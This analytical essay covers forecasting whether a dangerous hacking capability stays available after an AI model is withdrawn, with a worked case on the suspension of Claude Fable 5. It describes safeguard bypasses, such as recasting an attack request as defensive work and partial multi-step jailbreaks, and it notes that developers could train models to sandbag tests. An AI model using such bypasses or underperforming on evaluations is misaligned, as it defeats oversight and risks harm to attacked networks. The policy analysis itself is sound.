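Testing can show whether the weights still contain a capability, but not whether anyone will leak them, whether a rival will publish an equivalent, or how many users will give up rather than switch to another system. These depend on what people do, as reoffending does. Tools for predicting reoffending mostly have AUCs of around 0.7, even after decades of work and thousands of cases. A new tool for predicting leaks and switching probably won't do much better at first.

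Forecasters have fewer cases to learn from in AI than they ever had in crime. Fazel and colleagues could draw on nearly 25,000 people. If a forecaster judged ten withdrawals and got eight right, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy would run from about 49% to 94%, so the forecaster could be excellent or no better than a coin toss.

Counting copies doesn't solve this, because identical copies all give the same result. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model also tend to share its weaknesses. Statisticians adjust for such clusters with a formula:

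effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of records, m is the number in each family, and ρ measures how alike the members of a family are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different families) to 1 (identical). Suppose a dataset has 200 models in ten families of 20, with ρ at 0.8. The effective number of records is 200 ÷ 16.2, or about 12, so a validation study that reported 200 cases would greatly overstate how much evidence it had.

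People also change much more slowly than AI does. Steadman's team examined many background facts about the patients who went back to secure hospitals, and only age and criminal history made a difference. Half a century later, Dressel and Farid found that a formula using age and previous convictions could nearly match COMPAS. A score for AI systems is unlikely to stay accurate that long. By the UK AI Security Institute's measure, open models have narrowed the gap with closed ones at hacking since 2025, so a tool fitted to the withdrawals of 2024 would reflect a time when substitutes took longer to arrive.

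Developers can also adapt to a test more easily than offenders. A defendant may lie about his friends but can't change his age or his convictions, whereas a developer can train a model to underperform on the test. The facts that are hardest to fake, such as whether the weights are public and how long they have been available, may therefore be among the most useful for prediction. Anyone who proposes an elaborate score should first show that it beats a rule based on only those two facts.

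## Combining the evidence into a forecast and checking it

A regulator may have test results, a search for copies, an estimate of the lag and some evidence about past takedowns, and must use them to make one decision about one model. The arithmetic for combining the four routes is simple, but working out how the routes affect one another is harder. The same four estimates can give quite different totals depending on those effects.

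### A six-month forecast for model N

In an invented example, a developer withdraws a hosted model, N, on 1 March 2028. The developer's tests had found that people with no security training could use N to break into a practice company network. These beginners needed in-house software that got N past its refusals and guided it through each stage, and nobody outside the company has that software. The forecast question is whether, on 1 September 2028, at least five of ten such beginners, each given 40 hours and $500, could break into the network with whatever models and software they can then obtain.

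The beginners need both a capable model and software to steer it. The forecaster estimates a 50% chance that somebody will release good enough software by September, and also estimates whether each route will supply a model.

| Route | Main consideration | Chance of a model | Chance that beginners can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restricted system | The developer may restore N with safeguards that such software could beat | 20% | 10% |
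| Copies | A company that hosted N has reported a break-in | 40% | 20% |
| Rebuilding | Someone may train an open model on N's saved answers | 10% | 5% |
| Another system | Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months | 60% | 30% |

The 10% for the restricted system is the chance that beginners can use N, because the question is about beginners. N almost certainly still has the capability, since the developer kept the weights.

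Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also split risks into steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, because experts find a narrow step easier to estimate than a whole scenario. But they warn that a very detailed model leaves out some of the ways events could unfold. Experts who estimate small steps separately may also each imagine a different scenario, so their combined figures may not describe any real one.

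If the routes are independent, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each one fails and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.52

There is then a 52% chance that the capability remains available to beginners. Leaving out the other systems gives 1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95), or 32%, which is the chance that it remains available through N or its descendants. Someone judging whether the developer has contained its own model should use the 32%, while a company worried about being attacked should use the 52%, because an attack does the same harm whoever developed the model.

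The forecaster can also set limits on the total without assuming independence. The total can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest route, 30%, or higher than the sum of all four, 65%. These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, and no tighter ones are possible from the four probabilities alone. The total would be 30% if the other routes succeeded only when another system was also available, and 65% if no two routes ever succeeded together. For N and its descendants, the limits are 20% and 35%.

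*Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives similar limits for the chance that at least a given number of events occur. For N, the chance that two or more routes succeed could be from zero to 32.5%, and would be 12% if the routes were independent. That chance matters to a regulator who plans to close one route, for instance by having a leaked copy taken down, because closing it achieves little if another is open.

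### Why the routes are often dependent

Forecasters often assume independence between a risk model's inputs because it makes the arithmetic easy. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, says this assumption is very common but rarely scrutinized, and points out that the inputs may depend on the same data, mechanism or expert opinions.

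For N, the routes have an obvious common cause, because beginners need the steering software whichever model they find. If nobody releases it, all four routes fail together. The forecaster should therefore count the 50% once, rather than separately for each route:

0.50 × [1 − (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.40)] = 0.41

The chance that at least one route succeeds falls from 52% to 41%, but the chance that two or more succeed rises from 12% to 20%, although none of the individual estimates has changed. A shared cause makes it more likely that all the routes fail, and also that several succeed and leave the regulator with more than one to close.

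The calculation still treats the arrival of each model as independent, which is doubtful. A leaked copy of N would make rebuilding easier, because anyone could collect as many answers from it as they wanted. A rival's release might persuade the developer to restore N, on the grounds that keeping it offline no longer protects anybody. Both links make the routes more likely to succeed together, but other links make that less likely. If a good open model appears in May, few people will bother to distil N's saved answers, and a thief has less reason to publish the stolen weights. The forecaster therefore can't assume that treating the routes as independent always overestimates the risk.

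A forecaster can track such links in a table that lists every route as both a row and a column. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a similar table to study how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development. Each cell records whether one development could cause another or make its effects worse. A four-by-four version for N would take an hour to fill in and show which probabilities the forecaster needs to estimate together.

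A more formal version is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, with the probability of each event given those that influence it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents AI-assisted attacks this way. A network requires many more estimates than four separate probabilities, so it is worth building only if there is evidence about how the events influence each other.

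### Ranges, and what to test next

A forecaster who says 41% probably doesn't mean 35% would be wrong. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. For N, the forecaster could then vary one input at a time across its range and recalculate the total. The ranges here are invented too.

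| Input | Plausible range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases steering software | 25% to 75% | 21% to 62% |
| Another capable model is available | 40% to 80% | 37% to 46% |
| A copy of N is available | 20% to 60% | 38% to 44% |
| The developer restores N in a usable form | 10% to 35% | 40% to 43% |
| Someone rebuilds N | 5% to 20% | 41% to 42% |

The forecast depends far more on the steering software than on anything else, so further testing should start there, even though the reported break-in would probably get more attention. The developer still has N, so it could let ten beginners attempt the practice network with N and whatever steering software is already public. If they succeed, suitable software already exists, and the forecast rises, but only to about 83%, because beginners would still need to find a capable model outside the test. If they fail, the forecast should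 fall, but not to zero, because better software could still appear before September.

The forecast is 15% with all five inputs at their lowest values and 72% with all five at their highest. That range is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because the forecaster is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all five. It may be about right if one mistaken belief, such as that criminals have little interest in these tools, has influenced every estimate.

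Murray and colleagues use a computer to draw thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges and report the spread of the results. Drawing each input separately means assuming independence again, and the range may come out too narrow. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that left out or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges than his method, which covers every pattern of dependence consistent with the inputs.

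The forecaster should publish a single probability as well as a range, because a range as wide as 15% to 72% is nearly impossible to prove wrong. For N, the forecast could read "41%, with a plausible range of 15% to 72%, assuming that every route needs the same software and that the models' arrivals are otherwise independent". Anyone who rejects either assumption can then recalculate the total.

### Expert judgement, a fixed rule or a mixture

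The estimates for N depend on judgement. Murray and colleagues gather expert opinion with a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first estimate alone, then discuss their estimates as a group, then revise them privately, and the organisers combine the revised figures. Estimating alone first stops the most senior or talkative person from setting everyone else's starting point.

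Murray and colleagues tested a reviewer's attention by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one reviewer and three altered figures, and noticing an odd number is easier than estimating an accurate one. Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, since few people know both AI and the relevant field. Language models may agree mainly because they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

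A fixed scoring rule gives the same answer whoever applies it. For example, a rule with invented numbers might start at 40%, add 40 percentage points if the weights are public, and subtract 10 if the model was in service for less than three months. A developer can't lower the score by arguing, and researchers can check the rule against later cases. The numbers are hard to choose, though, because too few models have been withdrawn to estimate them from data. A rule also leaves out anything its author didn't think of, so this one would give N the same score with or without the break-in.

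Fixed rules predicted reoffending better than people who weighed many facts without feedback, but those rules came from thousands of cases. A rule invented for AI without such data is still expert judgement, applied more consistently.

For now, a mixture seems best. The rule supplies a starting figure, and the experts may change it if they write down why. If the rule gives N 30% and the experts would say 50% because of the break-in, they might publish 40%. They should record all three figures so that somebody can later compare them with what happened. If the experts' changes make the forecasts worse over several years, the regulator should allow fewer changes.

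### When a probability is high enough to act

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for emergency protection of small companies' networks in case beginners get a substitute for N. A false alarm means paying for protection that nobody needed. A miss means leaving the companies exposed when the attacks come. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of not acting is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when:

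p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The forecast of 41% is well above that, and so is the 30% that the four routes give under the most favourable pattern of dependence. The government can therefore act without settling the argument about shared causes. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the argument affects the decision because 52% is above the threshold and 41% is below it.

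The 10% threshold also affects which test is worth running. If the government knew that no other capable model would be available, the forecast would fall from 41% to 28%, and the government would still act. Of the five inputs, only the steering software could bring the forecast below the threshold.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. The rule can also show how someone weighs the two mistakes. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An official who won't act on a probability of danger below 50% is treating a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm, perhaps without meaning to.

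Vickers and colleagues also use the threshold to judge whether a test is worth using at all:

net benefit = share correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × [threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)]

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 restricted systems are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of those and 190 safe ones. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit of restricting only the flagged systems is 0.040 − 0.190 ÷ 9, or about 0.019. Restricting every system gives −0.056 and restricting none gives 0, so the test is useful. At a threshold of 20%, the test's net benefit is −0.0075, and the regulator would do better to ignore it and lift every restriction.

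The simple rule assumes that the action works. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give a version for treatments that only partly work. Applied to AI, and with harm to victims and the cost of the measure counted equally, it becomes:

threshold = cost of the measure ÷ (harm if nobody acts × share of that harm the measure prevents)

If the measure costs 1 unit and the harm would be 10 units, a fully effective measure has a threshold of 10%, as before. A miss is 9 units worse than acting, because the 1 unit the government didn't spend offsets part of the harm. If the measure prevents only 40% of the harm, the threshold rises to 25%. If it prevents less than 10%, it isn't worth its cost even when the danger is certain.

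### Opposite responses to a high forecast

A high probability that a capability will survive withdrawal can be a reason to leave the model in service. If N had stayed in service, beginners would certainly have had a capable model, so their chance of breaking in would have been the 50% chance of suitable software. Withdrawing N lowers this to 41%, a relative reduction of only about 17%. If withdrawal harms honest users by 1 unit and a break-in would do 10 units of harm, withdrawal is worthwhile only when the chance of a break-in without it is above 1 ÷ (10 × 0.17), or about 58%. That chance is only 50%, so on these figures the developer should restore N.

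Leaving N in service also lets the developer see some of the misuse and close suspicious accounts, provided it actually looks.

But these figures cover only what beginners can do on 1 September, and a withdrawal also prevents harm before then. Suppose the software exists from the start and each model that arrives is equally likely to do so at any time in the six months. On average, beginners would then have a model for only about 49% of the period, compared with all of it if N stayed in service. Withdrawal would therefore prevent about half the harm, which lowers the threshold to about 19%, so the developer should keep N offline. A forecast that covers only the final date can miss this benefit of delay.

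For an unreleased model, the same high forecast supports acting early. If copies of the weights would almost certainly survive a later withdrawal, a developer deciding whether to publish them can't count on withdrawal as a safeguard. Tse and colleagues recommend releasing in stages and give GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The partners could have found a serious problem while Z.ai still held the only copies.

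Barnett argues that governments should act even earlier and prevent the training of models that could cause a catastrophe or help build other models that could. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival.

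The main objection to early action is that it relies on the least evidence. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, and developers would lose the benefits of some models that would have turned out to be safe. Barnett's case is strongest for dangers from which a society couldn't recover. It is much weaker for a model that makes fraud a little easier, since society could recover from a mistake there and officials could learn from it.

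Governments can also spend the money on protecting likely targets. Backups and prompt software updates help a company however the attacker got the model. For biological threats, Tse and colleagues mention requiring DNA manufacturers to check the sequences customers order. If protecting small companies prevents 40% of the harm, the threshold for funding it is 25%, so the forecast of 41% justifies the cost. Protection can be slow, though, and attackers may move on to unprotected companies. Open models also help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems, and Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access.

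Estimating each route separately helps in choosing between these responses. If most of the probability comes from rival systems, protecting targets is probably a better use of money. If most of it comes from copies that only a few companies hold, securing those companies' servers may do more.

### Monitoring and review dates

Someone has to watch for signs that the published forecast for N is going wrong. A weekly search of model-sharing sites can look for N's weights and for models whose makers claim to have copied it. Companies that host open models can report attempts to use them for break-ins. Tse and colleagues also suggest using abuse of similar hosted models as an indirect sign of what people are probably doing with open ones. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Monitors can't test everything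 they find, so they should decide in advance which models to test, perhaps by size or number of downloads.

The forecaster should set a review date and list the events that would trigger an earlier review. For N, the review could be due on 1 June, or sooner if another model passes the practice-network test, some of N's weights appear online, or the developer announces that N will return to service. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training, tools or form of release changes significantly. If N returned with a new classifier, it would therefore need a new test, even under the same name.

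If no model has appeared by any route by 1 June, the forecast should fall. The chance of a usable copy appearing within six months was 40%. If it was equally likely to appear at any time, the chance was 20% for the first three months and 20% for the last three. Given that nothing has appeared, the chance for the remaining three months is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. Updating every route in the same way and leaving the software estimate at 50% lowers the forecast from 41% to 32%. The fall should be smaller if the search could easily have missed a copy.

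The forecaster should keep the March forecast and score it separately from the June one. A forecast made a week before the deadline is usually much easier to get right, so overwriting the March figures would make the forecaster's record look better than it is.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure for forecasts of this kind is the Brier score. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

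Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If the capability is available on 1 September, the forecast of 41% scores (0.41 − 1)², or about 0.35. If it isn't, the forecast scores 0.41², or about 0.17. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes 41% but announces 10% to avoid alarming people, the expected score is 0.41 × 0.81 + 0.59 × 0.01, or about 0.34. Announcing 41% gives an expected score of about 0.24, which is better because lower scores are better.

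The score can also show whether the experts, the rule or the mixture does best. If the rule gives 30%, the experts 50% and the mixture 40%, and the capability survives, they score 0.49, 0.25 and 0.36. The average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their two scores, which here is 0.37. Averaging is therefore a safe choice when nobody knows which source is better, but over many cases it will usually score worse than the better source.

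A good score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten withdrawn models a 70% chance of keeping a dangerous capability, and seven keep it. The Brier score is 0.21, which is better than always saying 50%, but someone who knew only that about 70% of capabilities survive would have done equally well. A second forecaster gives 90% to five of the models, all of which keep the capability, and 40% to the other five, two of which keep it. This forecaster gets a better score, 0.125, by telling some of the cases apart.

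Ten cases can't show much about calibration either. If seven of ten events forecast at 70% occur, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 40% to 89%. If 70 of 100 occur, it still runs from about 60% to 78%. Regulators may need many years to collect 100 independent cases, since models from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. Scoring the four routes separately provides more data on each withdrawal, but not four times as much, because the routes share causes.

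### Signs of a bad assessment

Long before anyone can calculate a score, a reader can often tell that an assessment will be hard to check or that its author has skipped something important. These are reasons to send it back:

- It doesn't name a class of user.
- It includes no comparison system.
- It gives no date by which the capability should be available or gone.
- It uses a word such as "significant" in place of a probability. Murray and colleagues point out that such predictions are much harder to prove wrong.
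- Its author tested the model only with the safeguards on, although the forecast covers people who could remove them.
- It gives one total without the separate routes, or combines the routes without stating how they depend on one another.
- It recommends withdrawal because the model is dangerous, without estimating how much harm withdrawal would prevent.
- It treats a search that found no copies as proof that none exist.
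- The developer or regulator whose decision is under review will also judge whether the forecast came true.

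## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release and let it return less than three weeks later. A forecaster would have had plenty of evidence on the day of the suspension, because Anthropic had already published detailed tests of the model. But most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the model back in service, and officials have said very little about their own assessment.

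### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

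The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign national, including its own staff, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on access to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by 10 pm, according to The Decoder.

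The order applied to some users, but in practice it shut down a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A forecaster who had read only the order could easily have failed to predict the shutdown, because the order's effect depended on what Anthropic could enforce.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

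Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes more sense if the Commerce Department cared mainly about who could use the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it. That risk is easier to manage with named customers than with the general public.

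### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them. On Fable 5, a simple detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. If the request is blocked, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead on most services. Mythos 5 has no such block on cybersecurity work, and only vetted partners could use it. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models earlier in June.

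Anthropic tested the models without their safeguards. All the figures below are percentages.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software (CyberGym) | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.1 |
| Finding flaws and gaining at least some control over a program's memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Stages of an attack completed (ExploitBench) | 78 | 69 | 40 |
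| Working attacks from known Firefox crashes | 88.4 | 70.8 | 8.8 |

Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, but it was ten times as likely to turn a Firefox crash into a working attack. The UK's AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found them about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. On expert-level tasks, they outperformed GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested.

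Only Fable 5's safeguards, therefore, kept the public from using these abilities. In a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow bypasses and no universal one. AISI made more progress against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its testers had a bypass that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

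### The government's case

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes the administration's reported reasoning that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Fortune (2026) adds that officials reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

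FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the most serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that is true, a member of the public could have used Fable 5 to build attacks at roughly the rates in the Mythos 5 column.

Officials also criticised how Anthropic behaved. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company knew someone might bypass the safeguards and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Officials told FOX Business that the company had dismissed their concerns on 12 June. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused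 to fix anything. A forecaster might use the dispute to estimate how long the suspension would last, but it is not evidence of what the model could do.

The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, appeared before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. Forecasters cannot learn from these statements what the evaluation found.

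### Anthropic's reply and an outside review

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the demonstration the company had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

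Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused their first request but complied when they described the task as ordinary defensive work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She considered this normal defensive use.

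Moussouris wasn't a wholly independent reviewer, since Anthropic had given her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her account contradicts the claim that the workaround opened up the model's full abilities. It deserves more weight than the anonymous officials' account because she had read the report and described its contents under her own name. However, she doesn't mention seeing anything from the five other companies.

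Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their signatures add little to her own assessment.

### What the comparison tests support

Anthropic later gave the tasks in the report to other models, which amounts to a narrow substitution test. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration.

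This is good evidence that what Amazon reported had substitutes. The open letter also says that other models, including Kimi K2.7, can reproduce the findings. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so an American export order could hardly keep foreign hackers from using it. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much help it got, so the tests don't show that the substitutes were equally quick or easy to use.

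The tests provide no evidence that the underlying model's other abilities had substitutes. A test that every model passes can't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Anthropic writes in the same post that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model".

The open letter overlooks this distinction when it says that models of the Mythos class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That is nearly true of reproducing known flaws, where Opus 4.8 came within six percentage points of Mythos 5, but badly wrong about building Firefox attacks. Officials made the opposite mistake if they assumed that one narrow bypass gave access to everything the model could do.

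### A classifier that blocks one technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic doesn't claim this. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success if each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, and about a 10% chance if each had a 0.1% chance. But Anthropic might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, and it says that whatever gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

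Both percentages cover only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to catch. A different technique may succeed much more often. Like other safeguards, the classifier also leaves the capability in the weights.

Users may still get the same help after this technique is blocked, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The new classifier probably did more to meet the government's objection than to reduce what an attacker could do.

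The guardrail also interrupts harmless programming work more often, according to Anthropic, and Moussouris complained after the model's return that such guardrails hinder defenders. By September Anthropic had the next version, Fable 5.1, which it says blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler named as the body that handles the government's assessments, thought highly of the safeguards already in place on 12 June. But it may have formed that view only during the suspension.

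### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Developers and governments have no agreed way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The four criteria in its proposal can be applied to the Amazon technique.

| Criterion | What would score high | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Even experts can work much faster than with existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
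| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low on Moussouris's account, high on FOX Business's |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Medium: an easy request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and available online | Low on 12 June, high a few days later |

Moussouris found the bypass easy, according to Fortune (2026), which also described it to the public three days after the order. A bypass can therefore become more severe on this scale even if the model doesn't change.

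Capability gain is the same as marginal risk, and a technique's score depends heavily on how the scale combines it with the other three criteria. Suppose each criterion gets 0 to 3 points, and the Amazon technique gets 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 3 for discoverability. Adding them gives 6 out of 12, which looks moderately serious. Multiplying them gives 0, which seems more sensible, because a well-known, easy technique does no extra harm if it adds nothing to existing tools. But multiplying would also give 0 to a powerful technique that nobody outside one laboratory has discovered yet, even though a state agency might discover it next week. A better rule might be to look at capability gain first and use the other criteria to decide how urgently to respond.

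The proposal doesn't specify a type of user, and it scores a bypass relative to other available tools, so the same bypass will score lower every year as those tools improve. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A useful scale would have to identify such a bypass before attackers used it this way.

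### A forecast made on 12 June

Using only what was known that evening, a forecaster could have asked two questions about the following month. The first was whether people without approved access could still get the help described in the Amazon report. They almost certainly could, because other public models already provided it.

The second is whether, on 12 July, a criminal group with professional programmers could use any AI model to build working attacks in at least 70% of attempts on Anthropic's Firefox test. That is roughly Mythos Preview's success rate. The percentages below are rough judgements to show the method.

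| Route | What was known on 12 June | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted system | Anthropic kept the weights and wanted to restore access. AISI had a partial bypass | 5% |
| Copies | Anthropic hadn't published the weights, and there was no public sign of a leak | 2% |
| Rebuilding | The public had Fable 5 for three days, with most hacking answers blocked | 1% |
| Another system | Only approved partners had Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 managed 8.8% | 5% |

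The first figure combines a 50% chance that Fable 5 would be back by 12 July with a 10% chance that the group would have a broad bypass. The Amazon report should barely have affected the 10%, because Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some bypasses. Suppose the forecaster had put the chance of a broad bypass at 9% before the report, and thought that a narrow bypass was certain to appear early if the safeguards were weak and 90% likely even if they were strong. The report would then raise the estimate to about 10%. AISI's partial success, which Anthropic had published on 9 June, was a better reason for concern.

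Few parties hold copies of a hosted model, so there are few to check. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models typically stay on servers in the United States and only access crosses the border. The reported concern about China could change this estimate a great deal. If the concern was that someone had stolen the weights, no export order could undo the theft, but if it was that people in China were using other people's accounts, closing those accounts would be enough.

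Rebuilding Fable 5 from its saved answers in a month was unlikely. Anthropic had given the model a classifier that detects attempts at distillation and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Even if some requests got through, the saved answers would have contained little about building attacks.

For other systems, Epoch AI estimated in May that open models lagged by four to six months. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so an open equivalent could be expected between August and October. GLM-5.3 came close in August, though nobody could have known this in June.

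If the routes are independent, the four chances combine to about 12%. However the routes are related, the total must lie between 5% and 13%. If Fable 5 had stayed in service, the first row would have been 10% and the total about 17%. On these figures, the suspension lowered the chance by roughly 5 percentage points. By the threshold rule, the suspension was worthwhile only if a criminal group with such a tool would do more than about 20 times as much harm as the shutdown. Counting the attacks the suspension might have prevented before 12 July would lower that multiple.

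The forecaster made this estimate without access to the Amazon report, CAISI's assessment or anything the five other companies had found. If any of these had shown that the workaround succeeded on the Firefox test, the chance of a broad bypass would have risen from 10% to near certainty, and the case for suspending the model would have been strong. According to Harvard Law Review, the public couldn't read the order until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Nobody outside the talks knew what would persuade the government to lift the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported on 30 June that it was still unclear which changes had addressed the department's concerns.

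### Whether misuse fell

Anthropic's account of the suspension gives no figures for misuse before, during or after it, so it doesn't show whether total misuse fell. Misuse of Fable 5 must have stopped while it was offline, but some of that misuse may have moved to other models.

Even with Anthropic's records, the effect would be hard to measure. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and many users were probably just trying it out, so those days are a poor guide to how much misuse would have followed. Anthropic deletes nearly all customer data from these models after 30 days, so by about 12 July it would have deleted most records from before the suspension, apart from any totals or particular cases it had saved.

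Opus 4.8 is a better comparison because it stayed in service throughout. Anthropic could check whether suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 rose after 12 June and fell again after 1 July, which would suggest that some people had switched to it from Fable 5. Anthropic would have to distinguish these people from the honest security workers who also lost Fable 5 that night, and it would still miss anyone who had moved to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7.
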